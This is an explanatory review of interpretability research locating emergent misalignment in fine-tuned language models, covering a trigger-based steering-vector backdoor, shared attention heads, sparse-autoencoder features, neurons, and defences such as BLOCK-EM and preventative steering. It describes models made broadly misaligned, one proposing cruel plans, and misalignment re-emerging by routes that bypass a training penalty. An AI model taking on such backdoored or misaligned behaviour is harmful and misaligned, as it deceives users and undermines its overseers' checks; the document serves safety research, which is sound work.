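Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with equal scores, so each gets 10 per cent of the attention. If the steering vector raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the trigger's share becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86 per cent. In a prompt without the trigger, no score rises, so the attention doesn't change.

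The head then copies information from the trigger to the last token. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of this information happens to point towards risk, which would tip the model towards the risky option. The vector could also push directly towards safety, which would decide the answer when there is no trigger.

An activation-patching experiment tested the role of attention by running the steered model with the last token's queries replaced by those from the original model. Replacing them in all layers stopped the trigger from working, so the backdoor depends on the changed queries. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. The experiment does not show that the last token attends to the trigger, or that what it copies from there represents risk.

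The model's accuracy on unseen examples was much worse in the interim version, in which the researchers trained it to behave normally, rather than safely, when the trigger was absent.

The backdoor shows that a constant change in the activations can alter a model's behaviour on some prompts and not others. A single fixed vector could therefore cause all the misalignment in a model that gives misaligned answers to some questions and normal answers to others.

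### Whether training finds existing concepts

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that training pushes the activations towards a concept the model already represents. This would explain why such simple changes have such broad effects, because everything that uses the representation would change together, including the model's description of itself. Cundy applies much the same idea to misalignment, proposing that training on insecure code strengthens a persona the model already has.

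The readable words in the risk vector and an experiment in the interim version both support the hypothesis. The experiment added the vector extracted from layer 22 to each of the 48 layers in turn. The vector affected the model's choices and its self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, as it would if both relied on the same representation of risk.

Work on mathematics also provides some support. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector in every layer and nothing else. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 1.1 to 70.4 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for rank-4 adapters and 76.5 per cent for full fine-tuning. The chat version started at 66.0 per cent and reached 87.2 per cent with either steering or full fine-tuning.

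Sinii and colleagues conclude that training amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. This conclusion rests on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. The rise from 1.1 per cent may also overstate how much the vectors improved the model's mathematics, because the scoring accepts only answers in a special box, which the original model may often have left out. The adapters' small advantage over constant vectors suggests that varying the added vector from token to token helps somewhat.

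The vectors for functions fit the hypothesis less well. Different seeds did not lead to similar vectors, and the vectors did not resemble the activation for the real function. We would expect both similarities if training had found the model's existing representation of the function.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The representations that adapters produced were at angles of about 74 degrees to the original model's, whatever the adapter's rank, and the paper concludes that the two are geometrically separate. A tool trained to break down the original model's activations into recognisable features also failed to reconstruct what the adapters added, so a developer who relied on such a tool to check a fine-tuned model could miss the change.

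An unfamiliar direction in the adapted layer could activate a familiar concept in a later layer. Later layers apply their own weight matrices to the residual stream, and these respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Two vectors with low cosine similarity can therefore have nearly the same effect on what a later layer computes. To test this, an experimenter could steer with vectors from different seeds and compare the activations several layers later. If the activations had moved in the same direction, a modified hypothesis would remain viable, in which the existing concept is located above the layer that training changed. Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

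## Tracing the change in models adapted at every layer

Single-layer experiments show which layers can be trained to produce a behavioural change, but not which layers produce it when every layer has an adapter. In that case, the resulting misalignment could depend on a few layers or on small changes in all of them.

To find which layers carry the behavioural change, researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Fine-tuning also changes things that have little to do with misalignment, such as the length and format of the answers, so researchers have to test whether the part that differs affects the misaligned behaviour.

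### Activation patching

The usual test is activation patching, in which an experimenter runs one model, replaces some of its activations with another model's, and measures how its behaviour changes.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on risky choices picks the gamble in some question with 90 per cent probability, and the original model with 30 per cent. An experimenter could test one attention head in layer 10 as follows.

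1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save what the head adds to the residual stream at each token.
2. Run the original model on the same question, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute from the altered stream as usual, and see how probable the gamble has become.

If the probability rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the head's changed output is enough to produce half the difference between the models. If it stays at 30 per cent, the changed output has no effect by itself.

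The experimenter can also patch in the other direction, putting the original output into the fine-tuned model to see how much of the risky behaviour disappears. The two results can differ. If either of two heads can change the answer on its own, patching one of them into the original model will have a large effect, but restoring only one in the fine-tuned model will have little.

Patching finds the parts of a model that the change passes through, which can be well above the layer where it began, so it doesn't show which weights training changed. Suppose only layer 5 has an adapter. A head in layer 10 keeps its original weights, but its input comes from the residual stream, which layer 5 has altered. The head's output therefore changes too, and patching it may change the answer.

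### Three attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used patching to look for the attention heads behind emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers with 16 heads each. They fine-tuned the model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, each time using rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices.

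All three models became broadly misaligned. On 168 questions outside the training domains, the misalignment rates were 26.8 per cent for the medical model, 34.5 for the financial one and 27.3 for the sports one. Haseeb and Tahir required a coherence score of at least 70, stricter than the usual 50.

#### Choosing a layer to read

A misaligned answer can take many forms, so the probability of one next word is a poor measure of misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir instead measured movement along a misalignment direction. They took 50 prompts, each with a prewritten aligned answer and a prewritten misaligned one, and ran each fine-tuned model on both. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation on the aligned answers from the average on the misaligned ones.

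They then took the activation at the last token of a prompt, before the model began its answer, and measured how much closer fine-tuning had brought it to this direction. For the medical and financial models, the cosine similarity rose most at layer 23, by 0.076 and 0.087. For the sports model, it rose by 0.0731 at layer 23 and 0.0732 at layer 35, the last layer. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 23 is the 24th of 36, two-thirds of the way up.

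Haseeb and Tahir used layer 23 for all three models. They warn that this choice does not identify where the misalignment first arises. The residual stream at layer 23 contains everything earlier layers have added, so a direction can be easy to read there even if training made the decisive change in a much earlier layer.

To check that the direction affects behaviour, they also steered each fine-tuned model further along it at layer 23. Misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the financial model and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. Only the sports model gave enough answers to make chance an unlikely explanation for the increase.

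#### Ranking the heads

Haseeb and Tahir took the 368 attention heads in the 23 layers below layer 23 and patched each one's output from the fine-tuned model into the original, one head at a time. They measured how far each patch moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. In the table, 21.4 means head 4 in layer 21.

| Training data | Five highest-ranked heads |
|---|---|
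| Medical advice | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 |
| Financial advice | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 |
| Extreme sports | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |

Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 are on all three lists. This overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. All the listed heads are in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If each list were a random draw of five from those 96, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be about 0.01.

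Some of the agreement may come from the set-up, however. The medical model generated all the answer pairs, so the three misalignment directions come from the same texts and may partly reflect their style or content. The three training configurations also specify the same random seed. If the adapters started from the same random numbers, they may have been more likely to develop similarly.

The five heads account for only part of the movement at layer 23. Haseeb and Tahir patched all five into the original model together on ten further prompts. As a share of the full difference between the models, the resulting movement was 22 per cent for the medical model, 48 per cent for the financial model and 52 per cent for the sports model. The rest must come from other heads or from the MLPs.

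#### Restoring the original outputs

The main test ran in the other direction. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those the original model produced on the same text. They used nine new prompts and sampled 16 answers to each. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

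| Model | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Selected heads restored | Random heads restored (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring the selected heads removed about three-quarters of the misaligned answers in the financial and sports models. In each of the three models, the selected set also did better than all ten random sets. If the selected heads were no better than random ones, this would happen about one time in 11 for a single model and, if the tests were independent, about one time in 1,300 for all three.

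The effect was much weaker in the medical model. Random heads also lowered its rate by 5.4 percentage points, which leaves 10.6 points due to the choice of heads (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2). The five heads also accounted for a smaller share of the movement at layer 23 in this model than in any other. The medical model wrote the answer pairs, but any bias in them towards its own style evidently did not make the method work better on it.

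The number of coherent answers rose in all three models, so the replacement did not reduce misalignment by making the answers incoherent. The result also does not depend on choosing the heads that happened to do best on the test, because Haseeb and Tahir ranked them on other prompts. But the test used only nine prompts, and these provoked more misalignment than the 168 used earlier, so the reduction on ordinary questions could be quite different.

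The random sets match the selected heads by layer, but not by how much each head's output changed in fine-tuning. The selected heads may be the ones that changed most, in which case restoring them would undo more of fine-tuning's effects in general. A control set of heads whose outputs changed by the same amount would test this.

A fourth model, fine-tuned on good medical advice, provides a partial check. Restoring the medical model's five heads in this model hardly changed its relative preference for misaligned answers, which went from −0.151 to −0.147. This preference is the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one.

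#### Swapping heads between models

Two models could use the same head for different purposes, so Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They used the same preference measure on the answer pairs for the nine test prompts.

Restoring the three heads to their original outputs lowered a model's preference for the misaligned answers. Using another fine-tuned model's outputs instead restored, on average, between 59 and 119 per cent of the lost preference. The medical model's outputs restored the least, 59 per cent in the financial model and 83 per cent in the sports model.

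Recovery on individual prompts varied widely around these averages, from 2 to 273 per cent. The effect was in the same direction every time, which suggests that the heads have related functions in all three models. However, Haseeb and Tahir only had the models score existing answers. They did not test whether a transplanted head makes a model write misaligned answers of its own.

#### What the search left out

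The adapters covered the MLPs as well as attention, but the search ranked only attention heads, so a head's high rank doesn't show whether it matters more than an MLP. MLPs could matter a great deal, since Ward and colleagues' reasoning model depended mainly on its MLP adapters and Epifano's adapter changed no attention weights.

These findings are compatible with the shared heads, because patching can also identify heads that only pass on a change from lower layers. The three heads in Haseeb and Tahir's models may be where several such changes converge. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from changes in the heads' own weights.

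The search also excluded every head in layer 23 and above, because a later layer can't affect what an earlier layer computes at the same or an earlier token. The excluded heads could still help turn the misaligned direction into words.

### Features in the residual stream

Another approach is to look for changes in the content of the activations, regardless of which part of the model produced them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many features respond to a recognisable subject or tone. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features and uses 64 of them for each token.

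Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. They trained a second version of each on good answers from the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes due only to the subject. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the harmful versions' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for the good versions.

All these runs used weights compressed to 4 bits, so compression evidently doesn't prevent emergent misalignment in general. That makes compression a less likely explanation for the blogger's failure to reproduce the effect in the coder model.

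#### How many features shifted

Vetter and colleagues calculated the shift in a feature by averaging its strength over 44 prompts in the harmful version and subtracting the average in the good version. If a sarcasm feature averaged 0.5 in the harmful version and 0.2 in the good version, its shift would be 0.3.

Between 7 and 27 per cent of the features shifted, depending on the model and layer. This range counts any feature that moved under either harmful or benign fine-tuning, so it is not the share involved in misalignment. Even 7 per cent of the 131,000 features is more than 9,000, but a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift.

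Vetter and colleagues categorised the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no clear connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger in all four models, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker.

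#### Which layers they examined

In each model, the safety-related pattern was clearest in one layer, located between about a third and just over half of the way through the model. The table also gives the highest misalignment rate that Vetter and colleagues produced by steering the good version with a single feature from that layer. They counted only settings that left at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

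| Model | Clearest layer | Other layers examined | Best single feature | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11 of 32 | 7, 15 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15 of 28 | 11 | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 20 of 42 | 9 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 31 of 62 | 40 | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Vetter and colleagues report that features for the structure of the prompt dominated the early layers and features for the structure of the output dominated the later ones. This is weak evidence that the change is strongest in the middle layers. Llama is the only model in which they tested layers both below and above the one where the change was clearest, and the higher of these, layer 15, is still below the model's halfway point. They did not examine any layer in the top third of any model.

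They say a systematic search across layers was not feasible. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature at one strength took three to five hours, so even a modest sweep would have required a lot of compute time.

#### Which features affect behaviour

Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features for steering tests across the four models, and 25 of them, all from the layers listed as clearest, caused misalignment. The strongest of these, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests that the assistant become uncensored or evil. When they strengthened it, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

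Features chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most almost never had this effect. In Gemma 2 9B, they produced an average misalignment rate of 0.06 per cent at their best strength, compared with 4.63 per cent for the selected features. Vetter and colleagues also found that the size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it worked for steering. The feature that steered Gemma 3 27B most strongly ranked only 87th, 120th and 92nd by shift after training on law, medicine and security respectively.

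Weakening a feature can also reduce misalignment in a model that is already misaligned. Suppressing that feature reduced misaligned answers from 35.0 to 5.4 per cent in the medical version of Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25.4 to 16.3 per cent in the legal version. Other features must therefore contribute to the legal version's misalignment, or be able to compensate when this one is suppressed.

The features don't show which part of the model was responsible, since any attention head or MLP up to layer 31 could have strengthened the jailbreak feature. Features may also explain only part of the change clearly, since a similar tool in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* failed to reconstruct what adapters had added.

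### Individual neurons in the MLPs

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines the MLPs, which the search for attention heads had left out. Shone and Dunlap compared each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The models they studied included some with emergent misalignment, some with backdoors, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's outputs.

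A neuron is one of the numbers in an MLP's internal vector. When it is active, it adds its column of the down-projection, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and a rank-1 adapter has the same form.

An adapter on the down-projection changes these columns. At rank 1, it adds

αaᵢb

to the column for neuron i, where aᵢ is the i-th number in a. It can therefore tilt the output of every neuron in the layer towards the same direction b, by a different amount for each. Low rank does not mean that few neurons change. Adapters on the MLP's other two matrices instead alter when a neuron is active and how strongly.

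Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. They also used the comparison to develop auditing methods that look for a trained behaviour in the weights. Examining the weights avoids one difficulty with patching, which is that a neuron's activation can change because an earlier layer has altered its input. A neuron's weights differ from the original only if training changed them.

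The approach depends on being able to tell what a neuron does. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that this is easier to tell from what a neuron writes than from what activates it. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The output is "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper.

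They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. That could help explain why Pepe and Tipirneni produced strong misalignment from layers as far apart as 21 and 41. If a direction means much the same at both depths, training could use it at either.

Other researchers are less confident about reading single neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar claim by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire. It also reports that Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind worries that an explanation of what a neuron does may never be complete.

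Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), restoring a small group of changed neurons brought back the lost answers in some of these models, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing.

### Where the three methods agree

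The head, feature and neuron studies all support the idea that fine-tuning mostly draws on what a model already has, as Wang and colleagues proposed for risk and Cundy for the misaligned persona. Shone and Dunlap conclude this directly. Vetter and colleagues used autoencoders made for existing models and found that strengthening one of the features could misalign a model fine-tuned only on good advice. Haseeb and Tahir provide indirect evidence. Three different datasets affected the same heads, which is more likely if those heads already had a suitable function, but the study did not examine what the heads do in the original model.

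The studies agree less on how concentrated the change is. Five of 368 heads carried about half of the movement towards misalignment in two models, but under a quarter in the third. One feature could produce more misalignment than fine-tuning did, yet fine-tuning shifted thousands of features. A few parts evidently have a large influence, but the rest of the change is spread widely, and much of it may be unrelated to misalignment.

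The heads and the features both suggest that the change is near the middle of the network. The three shared heads are a little over halfway up their model, and the clearest features are at or below the middle of theirs, except in Qwen2.5-7B, where they are slightly above it. But the search for heads stopped at layer 23 of 36, and the search for features did not reach the top third of any model. The one scan that covered every layer found that the sports model's misalignment direction was as easy to read in the last layer as in layer 23. Training may also not have needed to change a layer where the direction is easy to read. Experimenters can test this more directly by blocking a layer during training.

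Narrow training may make the change unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, visible even on the first few tokens of random text. They suspect that overfitting causes these biases, because mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely removed them. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning.

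Half of Epifano's training data was ordinary chat, and his model still became strongly misaligned. Repeating the searches on all-layer models trained on a similar mixture would show whether the same heads, features and neurons still stand out when the training is less narrow.

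## Blocking the change during training

If a behavioural change has to pass through one layer, keeping that layer's activations close to their original values during training should prevent the change. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained the model to give bad financial advice, using rank-16 adapters in every layer, and penalised changes to a few features at layer 20 in the direction of misalignment.

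### How BLOCK-EM chooses its features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 features from the roughly 131,000 in a sparse autoencoder for the output of layer 20.

1. They trained a copy of the model on the financial advice without any penalty, which made it broadly misaligned.
2. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts designed to bring out harmful behaviour. They kept the 250 features whose average strength had risen most and the 250 whose strength had fallen most.
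3. They steered both models with each of these features, to see whether it could make the original model misaligned and the misaligned model better behaved. About 80 features went through to the last step.
4. For each remaining feature, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Among the features that worked in both directions, they chose the 20 that removed the most misalignment.

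When Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped the steering tests and penalised the 20 features that had changed most, misalignment fell only partly. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce it.

### The penalty at layer 20

They then trained the original model again, comparing it at every step with a frozen copy that read the same text. For a feature that had risen in the misaligned model, the penalty at each token is

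max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's strength in the model in training and z₀ its strength in the frozen copy. If z₀ is 0.5, a rise to 0.8 costs 0.3² = 0.09, while a fall to 0.2 costs nothing. For features that had fallen, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The total over the 20 features, averaged over the tokens of the answer and multiplied by a constant λ, goes into the training loss.

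The penalty applies at layer 20 but affects the training of all the layers up to that point. It has no direct effect on the weights of layers 21 to 32. If the penalty works, misalignment normally passes through these features at layer 20, but it could originate in any of the first 20 layers.

### How far misalignment fell

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 new prompts. Two judge models rated the severity of misalignment from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21 per cent with little loss of coherence. Raising λ to 100,000 lowered it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

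Freezing layers 21 to 32 gave better results. The penalty then reduced misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent, while coherence stayed close to normal. The 38 per cent rate, with the top 12 layers frozen and no penalty, was almost as high as the rate with adapters in every layer, so changes to those 12 layers' weights contributed little.

Blocking the same 20 features also worked for other training data. Across six domains, including health advice, legal advice and vulnerable code, it reduced misalignment by 93 per cent on average with λ at 13,000. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14 per cent in relative terms.

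That small loss is surprising, because the trained task is itself to give harmful advice or write vulnerable code. BLOCK-EM separated the narrow skill from the general harm fairly well, at least over one pass through the data, although Betley's team thought this would be hard.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report even better results with a set of 42 features, but for the same setting they give the improvement on the trained task as 40 per cent in one passage and 25 per cent in another.

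They also repeated the procedure at layer 32, the last layer, where the penalty worked much less well. Late layers may be a poor place to control misalignment, but the layer 32 autoencoder came from the base version of Llama instead of the chat version, which could have made its features less accurate.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. After two passes with λ at 3,000, about 32 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features were still constrained, and the model had learned to produce the same behaviour in another way.

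Misalignment also returned when layers 21 to 32, which are above the penalty, were frozen, so the new route did not depend on changes there. The features might instead have changed their meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer controlled what it was supposed to. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this less likely, because the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations at layer 20 well.

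#### Patching the returned behaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching to look for the new route. In one test, they replaced the misaligned model's activations on the prompt tokens with those of the original model, one layer at a time. The model then wrote its answer without further intervention. Replacing activations below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or above. They regard this as weak but consistent evidence that the earlier layers are important.

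However, the test is biased towards early layers. Replacing the prompt activations at one layer affects the answer tokens only through their attention to the prompt in later layers. A replacement at layer 5 therefore affects 27 layers, while one at layer 30 affects only two. Early replacements could have a larger effect regardless of where the misalignment arose.

In the other test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the misaligned model's layer 20 activation at each answer token with the one the original model computed from the same text. None of the answers was then misaligned or incoherent, and the model refused only 2 per cent of the prompts. Layers 21 to 32 kept their trained weights, so those weights could not cause misalignment by themselves.

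This result is stronger, but it does not single out layer 20. The original model's activation at layer 20 has none of the changes from the first 20 layers, so substituting it into the fine-tuned model undoes them all for that token.

#### Other routes through the same layer

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the search for features on the model whose misalignment had returned, and found 20 more at layer 20 that could control its behaviour. They scored each feature by adding together the misalignment it can cause and the misalignment it can remove. The new features averaged 14 per cent, and the original set 24 per cent. They conclude that the penalty covered only some of the directions at layer 20 that can lead to misalignment.

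Penalising 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower during longer training. This fits their explanation, but larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, whichever model the features came from. A set of 100 features from the first search alone would have been a useful comparison.

Misalignment can return without the behaviour moving to another layer, because many directions in the same layer can have a similar effect, as Wang and colleagues found with their steering vectors for hidden functions. A penalty on 20 features can therefore fail even if all the misalignment still passes through layer 20.

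*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mostly learned their task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented misalignment while keeping more than 90 per cent of task performance. But only two of the 12 open models in the study consistently became misaligned, so the finding may not apply to every set-up.

### Misalignment carried by particular tokens

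The change may vary in strength across the tokens in the text as well as across layers. A chat template always surrounds the user's question with markers, and often a default system prompt, that are the same in every conversation.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested whether such tokens carry behaviour learned in fine-tuning. A model's KV cache stores the keys and values of each token it has processed, for attention to use later. Loos and Eberle gave the original model a fine-tuned model's cache, and then did the reverse. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the original model still uses its own weights to write the answer, but it attends to keys and values that the fine-tuned model computed from the prompt.

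The experiments covered 12 tasks on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using rank-32 adapters on all the linear modules. Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers before training on bad medical advice, but did so 7.2 per cent of the time afterwards. The original model gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. Using the original model's cache in the fine-tuned models mostly removed their misalignment.

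Habits such as always replying in German usually transferred with the cache, but skills such as extracting data into a set format mostly did not. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA can act like steering written into the prompt, activating behaviour the original model is already capable of.

They also extended the borrowed cache one token at a time and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved towards those of the fine-tuned model. Most of the user's question made little difference. The large shifts came at a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, and for misalignment the last token before the answer mattered especially. These tokens are identical in all the training examples, so training can attach a behaviour to them, and they remain in the prompt when a user asks about something else.

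This would help explain how bad medical advice affects answers on unrelated subjects. Loos and Eberle cite *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) for the idea that misalignment "piggybacks" through the cache onto questions outside the training domain. They also cite it as an example of preventing unwanted behaviour by limiting how much fine-tuning can change the way a model processes particular tokens. Their own results support that approach, although they did not test it in training.

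None of this shows that the change is in a particular layer. Each token has keys and values in every attention layer that uses this kind of cache, and Loos and Eberle replaced them in all of those layers at once. Even if misalignment depended on a single template token, it could still involve 30 layers. The attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in several misaligned models might carry information from the template to the answer, but neither study tested that.

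The finding suggests a possible gap in BLOCK-EM, which penalises features only on the answer tokens. Training could change how the model processes the template without directly incurring the penalty, as long as the 20 features did not trigger it during the answer. Extending the penalty to the prompt tokens would test whether misalignment returns through such changes.

Loos and Eberle warn that their results may not hold for larger models or broader tasks. The shift in word probabilities may also not match the change in behaviour. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on their cache.

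### Steering during training

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed another method, preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait on purpose during fine-tuning. The experimenter adds an "evil" vector (the model's average activation on evil answers minus its average on helpful ones) to the activations at a chosen layer, then removes it when training ends.

The vector already moves the activations towards the trait, so the weights no longer need to change in that direction to fit harmful training examples. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, checked this by measuring the training signal at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Training pushed the activations further towards evil without the vector, but pushed them back when the vector was added. When they removed this part of the signal, the protection weakened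 but did not disappear, so the explanation is incomplete.

#### Results from steering one layer

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on the same model, also at layer 20, with rank-32 adapters in every layer. They measured misalignment on general questions and on held-out questions from the training domain.

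| Harmful training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, with steering | Training domain, no steering | Training domain, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average. It left the trained behaviour almost intact for insecure code, but for the three kinds of advice it also suppressed much of what the model was supposed to learn. The evil vector may account for more of what a model learns from bad advice than from insecure code. This would be consistent with Drake and Eberstadt's suggestion that bad medical advice is closer to broad misalignment.

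Each score comes from a single training run, and Kaczér and colleagues note that absolute scores can change with the choice of judge. They also found that steering failed under reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66 to 91 per cent on mathematics problems without steering, but stayed at 66 per cent with weak steering and fell to 38 per cent with strong steering. A likely reason is that a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, and the steering vector corrupts them.

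Grant and colleagues also found that steering impeded harmless learning. On strongly evil training data, steering reduced the model's average evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100. When they wrote the evil examples in capital letters, the share of capitals in the model's answers fell from 99.4 to 50.8 per cent at the same steering strength. Stronger steering gave almost complete protection but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

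In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, BLOCK-EM had a better trade-off between reducing misalignment and performing well on the trained task than preventative steering did. The comparison covered one pass through the data, so it does not show which method works better in longer training.

#### What the choice of layer means

Experimenters choose a layer where steering works well, but fine-tuning might otherwise have changed the model at a different layer. *Persona Vectors* chose layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B from a sweep of steering effectiveness, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which reproduces the method using only that layer. A vector added at layer 20 also changes the input to every later layer.

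Kaczér and colleagues reduced misalignment by 94.3 per cent without intervening in any layer. They mixed ordinary chat examples into the training data, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted unusually poorly. These examples amounted to only 5 per cent of the data, and the model still learned the trained behaviour. A much larger share of ordinary chat did not protect Epifano's model, so the choice of examples or other parts of the set-up must matter.

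Kaczér and colleagues tried a different penalty on activations, which penalised any movement of the residual stream from its original values at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.8 per cent after training on legal advice, compared with 25.3 per cent without the penalty. The model also learned the harmful advice just as well, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain training. The result is therefore poor evidence against penalising several layers.

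*TrustMI* (2026) compares steering one layer with steering all of them, but during inference rather than training. Its vectors control how far an assistant trusts its user. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering layer 13 reduced misaligned actions from 21.0 to 14.7 per cent, while steering every layer reduced them to 1.7 per cent. Both versions used the same strength setting, but the all-layer version adds a vector at every layer, so its total effect on the residual stream may be much larger. Some of its advantage could come from that larger effect rather than from a need to steer several layers.

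## What a layer sweep can and cannot establish

A layer sweep usually identifies a best layer. The claim that this layer carries the behaviour can mean any of four things, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

1. An adapter in that layer alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Single-layer training tests this.
2. Undoing the change in that layer removes the behaviour from a model with adapters in every layer. Experimenters can test this by deleting the layer's adapter.
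3. The behaviour is readable in that layer's activations. The usual test is to look for a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones.
4. Ordinary all-layer training changes that layer most. Comparing the size of the weight change in every layer tests this.

### A four-layer example

To see how the answers can differ, suppose a model has four layers and a residual stream of three numbers: s for writing style, u for a cue, and v for harmfulness. All three start at 0. In the original model, layer 3 adds 3u to v, and layer 4 writes a harmful answer if v is at least 2.

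Fine-tuning with adapters in every layer then trains layer 1 to add 5 to s and layer 2 to add 1 to u. The adapters in layers 3 and 4 stay at zero. The model now gives harmful answers because v reaches 3.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which layer did training change most? | Layer 1, which adds 5 to the stream |
| Which adapter's removal stops the harmful answers? | Layer 2's, because v then stays at 0 |
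| Where is harmfulness first readable? | After layer 3, where v rises to 3 |
| Which layer could produce harmful answers if trained alone? | Any of the four |

An adapter in any layer could make the model write harmful answers. In layer 1 or 2 it could add 1 to u, in layer 3 it could add 2 to v, and in layer 4 it could produce the harmful answers directly, whatever the value of v.

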